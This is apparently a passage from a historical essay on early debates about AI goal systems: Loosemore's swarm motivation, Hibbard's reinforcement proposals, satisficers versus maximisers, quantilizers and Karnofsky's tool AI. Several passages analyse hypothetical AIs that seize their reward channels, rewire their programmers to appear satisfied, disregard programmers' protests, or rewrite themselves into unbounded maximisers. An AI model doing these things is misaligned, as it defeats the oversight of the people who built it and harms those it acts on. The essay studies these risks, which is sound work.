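Yudkowsky asked the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to describe how goals worked in Novamente, a system Goertzel was building. Goertzel (2002) replied in *Novamente goal system* that he still hadn't done so because that part of the system was so hard to explain in isolation.

That spring, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. People had made sensible-sounding arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. Goertzel thought arguments about the stability of an AI's goals were no better, and that real study would begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

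Yudkowsky replied on 3 May 2002 that a self-improving mind, unlike a weather system, makes choices. He argued that anyone who saw only random drift in such a mind would overlook the forces that keep it on course, and so could not build one. He added that the designers of a Friendly AI would have failed if the finished AI looked to an observer like a nonlinear system rather than a mind trying to improve itself.

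We can predict a ship's heading if we know it has a working autopilot, even though we can't predict every wave that will hit it. An AI that notices and corrects changes in its goals could be just as predictable, however chaotic its other processes are. But an autopilot doesn't rewrite itself, and Goertzel's doubt also applies to whether the correcting mechanism would survive repeated rewriting. Yudkowsky described what a successful design would look like and assumed that people could reach it by understanding alone.

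In August 2005 Phil Goetz, another member of the list, suggested that a theory of complex systems might show that an AI has a few very important goals and many minor ones, in a regular mathematical proportion. The theory might also identify a threshold in the number of possible next actions above which the AI's behaviour becomes more and more varied. Such findings could help predict whether a goal system will remain stable, but a cruel AI could have the same proportion of important to minor goals as a kind one.

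Goertzel (2008) later proposed a mathematical way of thinking about "goal drift", and warned readers that he had not proved anything.

### Motivation spread over many constraints

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who also wanted to build general AI, proposed a more definite alternative. He objected to what he called a goal stack, in which a system stores its goals as explicit statements and breaks them into subgoals. He thought this worked for a goal like "put the red pyramid on the green block", but that one as vague as "improve yourself" left the system's behaviour undetermined.

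Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, described thinking as the work of a swarm of simple agents, each trying to fit in with its neighbours, like molecules joining into larger structures. Outside signals fix the state of some agents, such as those connected to the eye. These agents act as seeds for larger structures, which make up what a person currently has in mind. The motivation system is another source of seeds. Its many agents push the swarm towards certain desires, and the swarm keeps settling back towards what he called "a large global attractor".

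A small network of on–off units can illustrate the idea. Let $s_j$ be 1 if unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the constraint between units $i$ and $j$, positive if they fit together and negative if they clash. Unit $i$ switches on when

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j > 0$$

Suppose one unit stands for a plan to keep everyone happy with a dopamine drip. A unit for "people smile" supports the plan with a strength of 3. Units for "people agreed", "people are free to leave" and "people stay healthy" each oppose it with a strength of 2. If the motivation system keeps all four units on, the total is 3 − 6 = −3, and the plan stays off. If an accident destroys one of the opposing constraints, the total is −1, and the plan still stays off. A system whose only goal is smiling people has no opposing constraints to keep the plan off.

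However, a utility function with the same four terms would also score the drip at −3. The protection in this example comes from the number of considerations, and Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2007 that a utility function can have any number of terms.

Loosemore claimed that an AI that started out feeling that it belonged with humanity would develop only ideas consistent with that feeling. He also claimed that it would preserve the feeling if it could redesign itself. He thought random damage was very unlikely to give it new, violent motives, just as a cosmic ray is very unlikely to give someone a working third arm. He did not think people were safe, but he planned to leave the selfish and aggressive parts of human motivation out of his design.

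The claim about redesign resembles Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's argument that an AI will protect its goals, and it has the same drawback. A system that always settles back towards its original motives will settle back towards bad ones if its designers make a mistake. Loosemore based the design on human motivation, which is also less steady than he suggests. People learn to like exotic foods, switch political parties and come to want money for its own sake.

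He did not specify the design in enough detail to test these claims. The 2011 post does not explain which constraints would produce empathy, how strong they would have to be, or how engineers would remove aggression without disturbing everything connected to it. He later told readers on LessWrong that he was keeping most of the design secret and referred them to published work on neural networks for the basic idea.

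### An AI that chooses its own motives

Loosemore had given much less weight to an AI's original motives in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005). He wrote that he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and afterwards wished he could switch off his anger for good. He believed this wish came purely from self-knowledge, not from another motive. An AI that understood its own motives could act on such a wish, he argued, so its final motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with".

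He imagined an AI, built with curiosity as its only motivation, that began to wonder what other pleasures it could give itself. It would see that some choices, such as a love of making paperclips, might lead it to wipe out all sentient beings, which are very rare in the universe. He expected it to choose compassion but did not think this was certain.

Brian Atkins, another member of the list, had asked where in its workings an AI that wants only paperclips would decide to override that goal. The story about the anger doesn't answer his question. A father who regrets shouting at his son presumably loves him, and that love is itself a motive. The curious AI would likewise need some reason to care that sentient beings are rare.

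### Local rules and overall behaviour

Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, also had a more general objection to designing an AI from a formula. His example was Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although none of the rules is about movement. He argued that no equation would ever derive all the regular patterns that emerge from the rules. Systems with many interacting, adaptive parts often behave like this, and he thought an AI that learned its own concepts would be one of them. An engineer who builds an AI from parts that follow the laws of probability therefore can't assume that the whole AI will reason that way.

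Yudkowsky offered to bet that he could describe how AIXI, which combines Bayesian reasoning with expected utility, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named, given infinite computing power. Loosemore replied that Ptolemaic astronomers could have said the same, because they could match any observed motion of the planets by adding enough epicycles (circles upon circles), even though the planets did not move that way.

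Yudkowsky might well have won the bet, since AIXI is an ideal that covers every computable environment. Winning would have shown that expected utility can describe intelligent behaviour, but Loosemore was asking what happens inside a system that produces it. In a 2007 paper, he recommended systematic experiments to find out how the parts of an intelligent system affect its overall behaviour.

His objection also applies to his own design. If nobody can work out the behaviour of such a system from its parts, nobody can know in advance that thousands of weak constraints will produce kind behaviour. In 2006 he accepted that guarantees were impossible and hoped for other signs of friendliness, which makes his confidence in 2011 harder to justify.

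### The nanny and the programmers

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked scenarios in which an AI is told to make people happy and does so by drugging or rewiring them. He blamed them on an assumed design he called "Canonical Logical AI", which has clearly defined symbols, explicit goals and a rule to maximise expected utility. He compared it with his own kind of system, which he now called "swarm relaxation". He wrote that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion of the other kind existed, namely people. This is evidence that a swarm relaxation system can be intelligent, but not that it will be safe.

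Richard Loosemore argued that scenarios in which an AI told to make people happy puts them on dopamine drips were incoherent. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities could be wrong and that it often had to cut its reasoning short. If it ignored its programmers when they protested that the drip was a mistake, it would be treating its own reasoning as infallible. Loosemore predicted that such an AI would notice the contradiction and turn itself into a swarm system, in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour. He rejected Omohundro's drives on the same grounds.

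Loosemore argued that an AI aware of its own fallibility would reconsider a plan to put people on a dopamine drip if its programmers protested. This argument works for an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest is evidence that it has misunderstood them. But an AI whose utility function measures dopamine could accept that it often makes mistakes and still be right that the drip would raise dopamine. The programmers made the mistake when they wrote the function, and Loosemore assumed that the AI would treat their mistake as its own.

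Loosemore raised a better objection to Yudkowsky's example of an AI with code for checking whether its programmers were satisfied. Yudkowsky had warned that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to consult its programmers before acting would do this without asking them first.

Whether checking with its programmers would stop an AI from rewiring them depends on how engineers build the check. If the AI has to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, rewiring them may be the best way to do so. If it can't carry out any plan until they approve, it needs their approval for the rewiring too. The engineers would still have to make sure that talking people into something counted as carrying out a plan.

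### Dividing a mind into intelligence and goals

On LessWrong, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI has two components, "the intelligent bit and the bit that has the goals", and that people can't be divided this way. The commenter's evidence was weakness of will. When someone sincerely wants to finish a thesis but watches television every evening, it is hard to say which is her goal. What people want also affects what they become good at, since a child who loves machines will probably learn more about them.

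One reply was that evolution's designs are untidy, so the human case is only weak evidence about what engineers could design. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could build an AI with a separate goal component. It is less helpful for predicting what people will build, especially if they train a network instead of designing its parts. Even if the reply fails, the objection does not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. A mind without a separate goal component could also have strange goals.

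Loosemore kept some division between an AI's intelligence and its motives. In 2005 he assumed "an intelligence, and a motivational system underneath", and said he had reasons from cognitive science for thinking this was necessary. He wanted to replace the list of explicit goals, but he still expected an AI's motives to come from an identifiable part of the system.

In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Pei Wang argued that the goals guiding a general-purpose AI's actions may conflict with those its designers gave it, because the system has to handle problems for which it lacks knowledge and resources. For example, a robot told to keep a house warm might adopt the subgoal of stocking the woodpile. In Yudkowsky's supergoal architecture, that subgoal loses its value as soon as the owners install central heating. But a robot with too little time to recheck all its subgoals might keep chopping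 wood.

### Goertzel's case for experiments

In October 2010 Goertzel criticised the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund his OpenCog project and given him the title of director of research. He was still one of its advisers. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, rejected the view that anyone who built advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for this view, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

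- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, it will fairly probably improve itself very rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the AI had a provably friendly design, such an improvement would very probably produce one that did not respect people's right to exist.

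Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He argued that human values had changed throughout history and would keep changing alongside AI. People understand these values largely through experience and empathy, so he thought an AI would learn them best by interacting with people. A critic on LessWrong replied that he had misunderstood the worry about fragility, which was mainly that giving an AI even roughly human values is much harder than most AI builders think. The reply corrects Goertzel's premise but leaves open whether teaching values by interaction would work better than writing them down.

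Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, studying their ethics as well as their thinking, and then deciding whether to go further or pause.

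The plan is safe only if these early systems can't suddenly become much more powerful. Goertzel thought such a jump was very unlikely before an AI had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent person. His disagreement with the institute was therefore largely about the speed of progress, and he could have made the same case about an AI with a utility function. His plan also assumes that an artificial toddler's behaviour is a good guide to how a more capable successor would behave.

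In another post that year, Goertzel (2010) said that modelling minds as systems for achieving specific goals had limitations. He later accepted that an AI's goals might change, and looked for ways to control the change. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) returned to the problem he had raised on SL4 more than twenty years earlier.

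### Goals that nobody wrote down

Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* presented his argument about the nanny to readers of LessWrong. In an online debate about the paper, he described a "clash of paradigms" between people who could not imagine an AI without a utility function and a stack of goals, and AI builders who would never use that design. One reader answered that an AI whose programmers don't write a utility function still has one, but they don't know what it is.

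Another reader thought the reply about unwritten utility functions was true but misleading. Google Maps can be said to have a utility function that favours short routes, but nobody worries that it will blackmail the president into building a road. The reply therefore doesn't show that an AI without an explicit goal will behave like a paperclip maximiser.

A correspondent on another mailing list had made the reply to Loosemore more carefully. He argued that any system of urges and constraints has a utility function equal to their weighted sum. This is nearly true of the small network above. If the constraints work equally in both directions and the units change one at a time, no change ever lowers the total strength of the active constraints. But that total measures how well the network's units fit together and does not rank states of the world. The network also stops when no single change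 would improve the fit, whereas a maximiser looks for the best plan overall. The network might therefore never reach a bizarre plan that scored higher.

The correspondent also argued that a system able to improve itself would make its motives more coherent. It has to know what counts as an improvement, so it must work out what its urges and constraints imply overall. If it can't, people will be tempted to add a part that can, because they will want a system that improves. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in 1999 that rational systems are more stable than irrational ones, which need extra code for their special cases.

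This is a serious argument against Loosemore's hope that an AI could improve itself while keeping its motives diffuse. But it depends on the AI trying to do as well as possible by a single overall standard, and Loosemore denied that his system would do this. He compared its self-improvement to the way people generally try to improve without being obsessed by it. The correspondent conceded that Omohundro had assumed an optimising system without saying so, and that once this assumption was stated, the claim that AIs will want to improve themselves was practically a tautology.

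The most practical reply was that nobody could tell whether an unspecified design was safe. In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Michael Wilson (2005) told Goertzel that an AI's behaviour had to be strongly predictable to some extent, a view he attributed partly to the institute. A month later Loosemore proposed building small AIs with different motivational systems and putting them in virtual worlds, to see whether they cooperated and how they reacted to threats. Wilson said the idea did not seem unreasonable, but called it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He thought that running the experiments and drawing general conclusions from them were both dangerous and difficult. He considered designing a stable, friendly motivational system a very hard problem, and thought that trying to solve it by trial and error would probably kill everyone.

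Wilson's reply answers the proposal, because good behaviour in a small virtual world is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave. But the institute had no finished design either. Nobody had written a utility function for human values, and in 2010 Goertzel claimed that his impractical GOLEM was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had published.

### Hibbard's move from reinforcement to utility

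Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, initially disagreed with Yudkowsky but later adopted utility functions himself. In 2001 he proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness and that engineers build the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. On SL4 the following year, he wrote that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. He expected this kind of learning to produce the ability to plan, if the machine could work out which earlier actions had led to a reward.

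Yudkowsky replied in December 2002 that such a machine would remove its own reinforcement system once it could modify itself. Suppose people's laughter has taught it to value telling jokes, and it foresees that people will tire of them and teach it to value silence. A silent future is a failure by its present values, so it removes the reinforcement system, and its values stay fixed at whatever it has learned so far.

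This assumes a machine that compares possible futures with what it values now. A machine that instead chose whatever led to the most reward would keep the reinforcement system and, as Dewey later argued, try to seize control of it. Yudkowsky also asked two questions that are difficult for Hibbard with either kind of machine: what would happen if people wanted more than happiness, and how the design could recover from its programmers' philosophical mistakes.

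Hibbard and Yudkowsky continued their dispute in 2006 over Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard objected that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky later answered that recognising the difference would not make the AI care about it. Yudkowsky's answer is right if the AI's values depend on a fixed program for recognising smiles, but Hibbard's objection is stronger for an AI that keeps learning from people what happiness is. In June 2006 Hibbard was still challenging critics who thought reinforcement learning could produce intelligence but not friendliness.

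By 2012 Hibbard was working with utility functions. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) still wanted machines to learn human values statistically, but no longer wanted to give them those values as rewards. Like Dewey, he worried that an AI might corrupt the source of its rewards, and he preferred a utility function based on the AI's model of the world.

Hibbard also thought numbers could settle conflicts between rules. In his example, a robot police officer that may not harm people, or let them come to harm, sees a gunman aiming at a victim, and the rules don't determine whether it should shoot. He scored nine possible outcomes, from 0 if both people die to 1 if neither is shot, and estimated how probable each was. The robot shoots because shooting has an expected score of 0.764, compared with 0.36 for holding fire.

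His more general reason was that incomplete or intransitive preferences "don't support the choice" of a best outcome. If an agent can't compare two actions, it may have no way to decide between them. If its preferences run in a circle, every option is worse than some other option. He thought breaking the continuity and independence axioms would not stop an agent from deciding, though its choices might change in unintuitive ways as its probabilities changed.

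An agent with incomplete preferences can still act, however. It can pick any option as long as it considers no available alternative better. Sometimes there is still a best option. If the agent prefers A to both B and C, it can choose A without being able to compare B with C. Completeness guarantees that an agent can compare every pair of options it might face, which is useful but more than it needs for most decisions.

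Hibbard also suggested that a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes was enough, because an agent could assign numbers to the outcomes and average them to choose between gambles. But many sets of numbers fit the same ranking, and they can lead to different choices between gambles. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one set to another.

He also argued that an AI's preferences should be complete because any choice people leave unspecified will fall to "some non-human process". That is a reason for designers to fill the gaps, but they could also build an AI that asks people what to do whenever it reaches one.

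## Proposals to limit the maximiser: satisficers, oracles and tools

Loosemore and Goertzel wanted to build AI without a utility function. Others kept the function but looked for ways to stop an AI from pushing it to an extreme. One proposal was a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough outcome. Another was an oracle or tool, a system that works out answers or plans and leaves people to act on them. Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Bostrom doubted both ideas, partly because they thought a limited system could easily become an unlimited one or build one.

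In his 2007 talk, Omohundro had suggested a simpler approach, which was to give an AI goals with built-in limits on its use of resources. He added that the AI would still be under pressure to acquire more if it could, but he gave no argument for this, and whether it is true depends on what the limit covers. Suppose a chess robot scores 10 for winning a game and loses 1 for every kilowatt-hour that its own meter records. It can avoid the penalty by doing its calculations on somebody else's computer, so it has a reason to find one. If the penalty covers all the energy used anywhere because of the robot's actions, that reason disappears, but the designers then have to define which energy use counts as a result of those actions.

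### Ten paperclips

Giving a maximiser a bounded goal does not necessarily keep its task small. Suppose an AI is asked to make ten paperclips, and its utility is 1 for any outcome that contains at least ten paperclips and 0 for any other. Like Bostrom's agent whose goal is just 32 paperclips, it keeps checking its work, and it builds better sensors if they would raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.99%.

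A satisficer with a 95% threshold accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Suppose it has three plans for making ten paperclips. Bending some wire has a 97% chance of working, ordering from two suppliers has a 98% chance, and building a powerful maximiser devoted to the task has a 99.99% chance. An expected-utility maximiser with the same bounded goal has to choose the third plan, while the satisficer may choose any of them.

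In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between giving an AI a wider target and letting it stop at the first plan that is good enough. He argued that if an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips never stops counting them, accepting any number from 999,000 to 1,001,000 won't help, because the AI can't be completely certain of hitting the wider target either. He then considered an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a better than 95% chance of success. People would expect it to build one factory, but the first plan it thinks of might be to make success as probable as possible, by whatever means. That plan passes the threshold, so the AI would have no reason to look for another.

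This argument is about what could happen and includes no estimate of how often it would. Suppose one acceptable plan in a thousand involves unleashing a maximiser, and the satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds in a random search. The chance of disaster is then 0.1% for each task. Over a thousand tasks, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a maximiser would not turn itself back into a satisficer. Simon's house seller did not face this risk, because buyers supplied the offers and no offer could change how the seller chose.

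### Whether satisficers want to become maximisers

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, made the stronger claim that a self-improving satisficer would have a positive reason to change. He described a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. For example, if its utility is the number of paperclips and its level is 9, it will be content when it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

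His argument starts from an inequality. For an agent $A$ and a utility function $U$,

$$E[U \mid A \text{ maximises } U] \ \ge\ E[U \mid A \text{ satisfices } U]$$

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer, which aims only for a set level of expected utility, sometimes makes a different one. A maximiser therefore achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, although Armstrong noted that this can fail if other agents punish maximisers. Suppose a satisficer has found a strategy that would reach its set level. It could also reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless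 designers can forbid every variant of this move.

The inequality shows that maximising is better by the standard of $U$, but a satisficer doesn't look for what is better. One reader asked why an agent that was doing well enough would not be happy to stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the agent's requirement, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. If remaining a satisficer always met the requirement, he said, the agent would be content to do nothing for ever. His reply works if the agent has no other acceptable plan. If it has one, it is indifferent between that plan and becoming a maximiser, so it is too strong to say that it "wants" to become one.

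Armstrong appeals to ease to break the tie, but this assumes that a satisficer prefers easy plans. Even if it does, the result depends on the task. Bending ten pieces of wire into paperclips is easier than rewriting its own code, so such a satisficer would make the paperclips. If it had to cure cancer, rewriting its code might well be easier than carrying out any cure it could find.

Another reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer is not indifferent to becoming a maximiser. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. She goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down, he offers her ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she can expect only 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for the ten and could expect 0.5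 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which is what she needs.

The example is sound, but Sally could also get to nine with a much smaller change, such as a rule that she must refuse the first prize. She doesn't need to change at all if she can choose a whole strategy before the show and stick to it. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer able to plan ahead like this would often behave like a maximiser already. A reader pointed out that it would still differ from a maximiser when several strategies reach the required level. If Sally needed only 8.5, accepting the nine would be good enough.

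The agent's behaviour also depends on whether the threshold applies to an average or to each outcome. One reader imagined a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The gamble yields ten on average, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it, although it would almost certainly get nothing. If each outcome counts for at most nine, the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent would rather make nine paperclips. But an agent that maximises this capped score has a bounded goal, which gives it a reason to keep recounting its paperclips. Armstrong had also tried requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold in future. He found that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its estimate could not fall if it received no new information.

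Preventing a satisficer from editing its own code would not be enough, because it could build a separate maximiser. It could also build a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, and such a machine might be extremely dangerous even if it maximised nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credited Simon with perhaps the first proposal to limit an agent by making it satisfice, but they were not convinced that this would be safe, because building a powerful goal-directed assistant is "a surefire way to satisfice". Their argument is a good reason to control which plans a satisficer considers, although a satisficer might choose a different plan that also meets its goal.

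A reader also objected that Armstrong had kept the agent's contentment outside its utility function. The reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. The reader preferred an agent whose utility is 1 if it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would not want to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because it would then make too many. Armstrong answered that this agent was already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. They eventually agreed that satisficers either are maximisers or soon become them, depending on the definition.

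This conclusion leaves very little room for any other kind of agent, because an agent with a limit in its utility function counts as a maximiser, and an agent with a limit outside the function is expected to remove it. But an agent removes a limit on how it chooses only if it judges its way of choosing by $U$ and looks for improvements, and a satisficer that is doing well enough has no need to look for them.

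Armstrong returned to the subject in March 2015 with three posts that appear in LessWrong's list on the *Satisficer*. The title of the first, "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", describes the more serious problem. A threshold does not determine which acceptable plan the agent picks, or what it does when no plan is acceptable, so nobody can judge whether a satisficer is safe until its designers specify both.

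Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used satisficing agents in their 2013 paper on AIs that build successors they can trust, but to simplify the mathematics rather than as a safety measure. Their basic agent has a goal that an outcome either meets or fails to meet, and it acts when it can prove that an action will meet the goal. It does not also have to prove that every alternative is worse.

### Quantilizers

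In 2015, Jessica Taylor of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to choose among good-enough plans. It was the first fully worked-out formal alternative to the maximiser from MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

Her agent, the quantilizer, starts with a distribution over actions that people have some reason to trust, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random. If $\gamma(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability

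$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

leaving aside ties at the boundary. With $q = 1$ it simply imitates the trusted distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that people might take.

Suppose a person asked to make money is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and only the plan with the highest expected profit would cause a market crash. The person has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, and a maximiser is certain to cause one. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its chance of causing a crash is 1%. If a crash does 1,000 units of harm and the other plans do none, the expected harm is 1 for the person, 10 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximiser.

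The same limit holds for any kind of harm. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is then

$$\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top } q}\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

because the sum on the right includes all the terms on the left and possibly some more. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution. With $q = 0.01$, the limit is a hundred times. The designers don't need to know what $c$ is, so the limit covers kinds of harm that nobody thought of. A bounded utility function gives no such protection against what it leaves out.

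Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best possible agent of its kind. According to a comment under *Explained simply quantilizers*, designers cannot do better if they know only that the trusted distribution's expected harm is bounded. Because the unknown harm could be concentrated in any single action, an agent can guarantee at most ten times the original expected harm only if it makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer applies the full tenfold increase to the actions with the highest expected utility.

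A quantilizer ranks plans and deliberately passes over the best one. This is wasteful by its own utility function and would be a mistake according to Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's arguments, but it protects people when the function omits something they care about. Whether the waste is worth avoiding therefore depends on how far the designers trust the function, which the coherence arguments don't address because they take the agent's preferences as given.

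MIRI thought the quantilizer might avoid the problem Armstrong had found with satisficers, which is that building a maximiser can be an excellent way to satisfice. Building one is not necessarily a good way to pick at random from the top tenth of a distribution. If people would build a maximiser once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would do so at most once in 100,000 times, even without a rule against it.

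*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, is less optimistic. It compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, but the paper points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. The protection comes entirely from the trusted distribution. Suppose engineers would respond to 5% of requests by writing a program that searches for the best answer, and these responses have the highest expected utility. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would write such a program half the time (0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5).

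*Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how designers should choose the level of risk. They would be tempted to keep making $q$ smaller, because performance would seem to improve each time until the system suddenly failed. The limit also depends on how safe the distribution is. If people cause a catastrophe 5% of the time, a limit of ten times their rate would allow one 50% of the time.

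Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in succession. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, and a person takes each with a probability of one in ten. The person causes the disaster about once in ten billion attempts. If each step has the highest expected utility when it comes up, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes all ten with certainty. If the quantilizer instead chose once among whole sequences of actions, it would be at most ten times as likely as the person to cause the disaster. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to problems in which an agent moves through a finite set of states, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, which means that this is not fundamentally harder than computing a maximiser's policy.

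Quantilization can also help when an agent's reward signal is unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that pick at random among situations whose reported reward is above a threshold. If a hundred situations pass the threshold, two of them because of faulty sensors, such an agent picks one of those two 2% of the time. A maximiser would always pick one of them if the faulty sensors reported the highest rewards. The paper leaves open how an agent could adjust the threshold as it learned.

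Random choice without a trusted distribution offers much less protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, using a distribution in which every option is equally likely. In Gallow's setting, one action leads to a single world, and another lets the agent choose among 99. If the agent's desires are random and its distribution makes all 100 worlds equally likely, a quantilizer has a 99% chance of ending up in one of the 99, the same as a maximiser. It would be more likely to avoid the larger set of options if the trusted distribution came from people who usually avoided it.

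Some methods that developers use with language models resemble quantilization. The comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions a simple approximation in which a program generates $N$ answers and takes the best. This makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was before, so taking the best of ten gives the same limit on harm as $q = 0.1$. The comment also notes that a common way of training chatbots on human ratings includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty discourages large changes overall but doesn't set a fixed limit on how much more likely any one answer can become.

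In a discussion published by Forethought, one writer called training a system that quantilizes over real-world plans an open problem. The discussion was about making AIs averse to risk, an idea that Salamon had also explored and that the writer considered similar in spirit to Taylor's quantilizers.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess. One of his main objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent with a utility function, and ignored the possibility of what he called a tool.

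Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A person who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into following its advice. Karnofsky accepted that someone could fit a utility function to what the program does, as to any behaviour, but no such function drives it.

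According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays a summary of the calculation, including the action, its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. He thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, and so make it either a tool or an agent. IBM's question-answering system Watson, for example, gave answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally have displayed a list of candidate answers with their scores.

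Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the question-answering "oracle" that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had discussed. He thought they had imagined either a confined agent with its own aims or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would not want anything. It could misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose.

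Karnofsky also believed tools would make it easier to learn from mistakes. He put the chance of disaster after switching on a Friendly AI at more than 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked its utility function, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. People could use a tool to see which actions would follow from a proposed utility function before giving that function to an agent.

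Supporters of the institute had already offered him several reasons why a tool would not remain a tool:

- An advanced AI will probably come from a program that rewrites itself, and such a program will be an agent. Karnofsky answered that people could run a tool through a fixed number of improvements and get a better tool at the end. He also expected any software capable of this to be useful as a tool already.
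- A tool has to gather information, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend further research to its users, who could gradually let it do more of the gathering itself.
- People will build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals do. He answered that anyone in such a hurry would not stop to apply a theory of Friendly AI either, so the remedy would have to be security measures against reckless builders.

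The answer about rivals is the weakest. It explains why Friendliness research might not help, but it allows that people may build agents even if tools are safer. Many could have ordinary reasons to do so, such as not having to pay someone to approve each step.

Karnofsky had a stronger case when he complained that the institute had not argued for its assumption. People had often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper, but in both that paper and a talk the same year, Omohundro assumed that an AI has goals, which Karnofsky was questioning. Muehlhauser, who read a draft of Karnofsky's post, agreed that the institute had not addressed tool AI in clear written arguments.

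### Yudkowsky's reply

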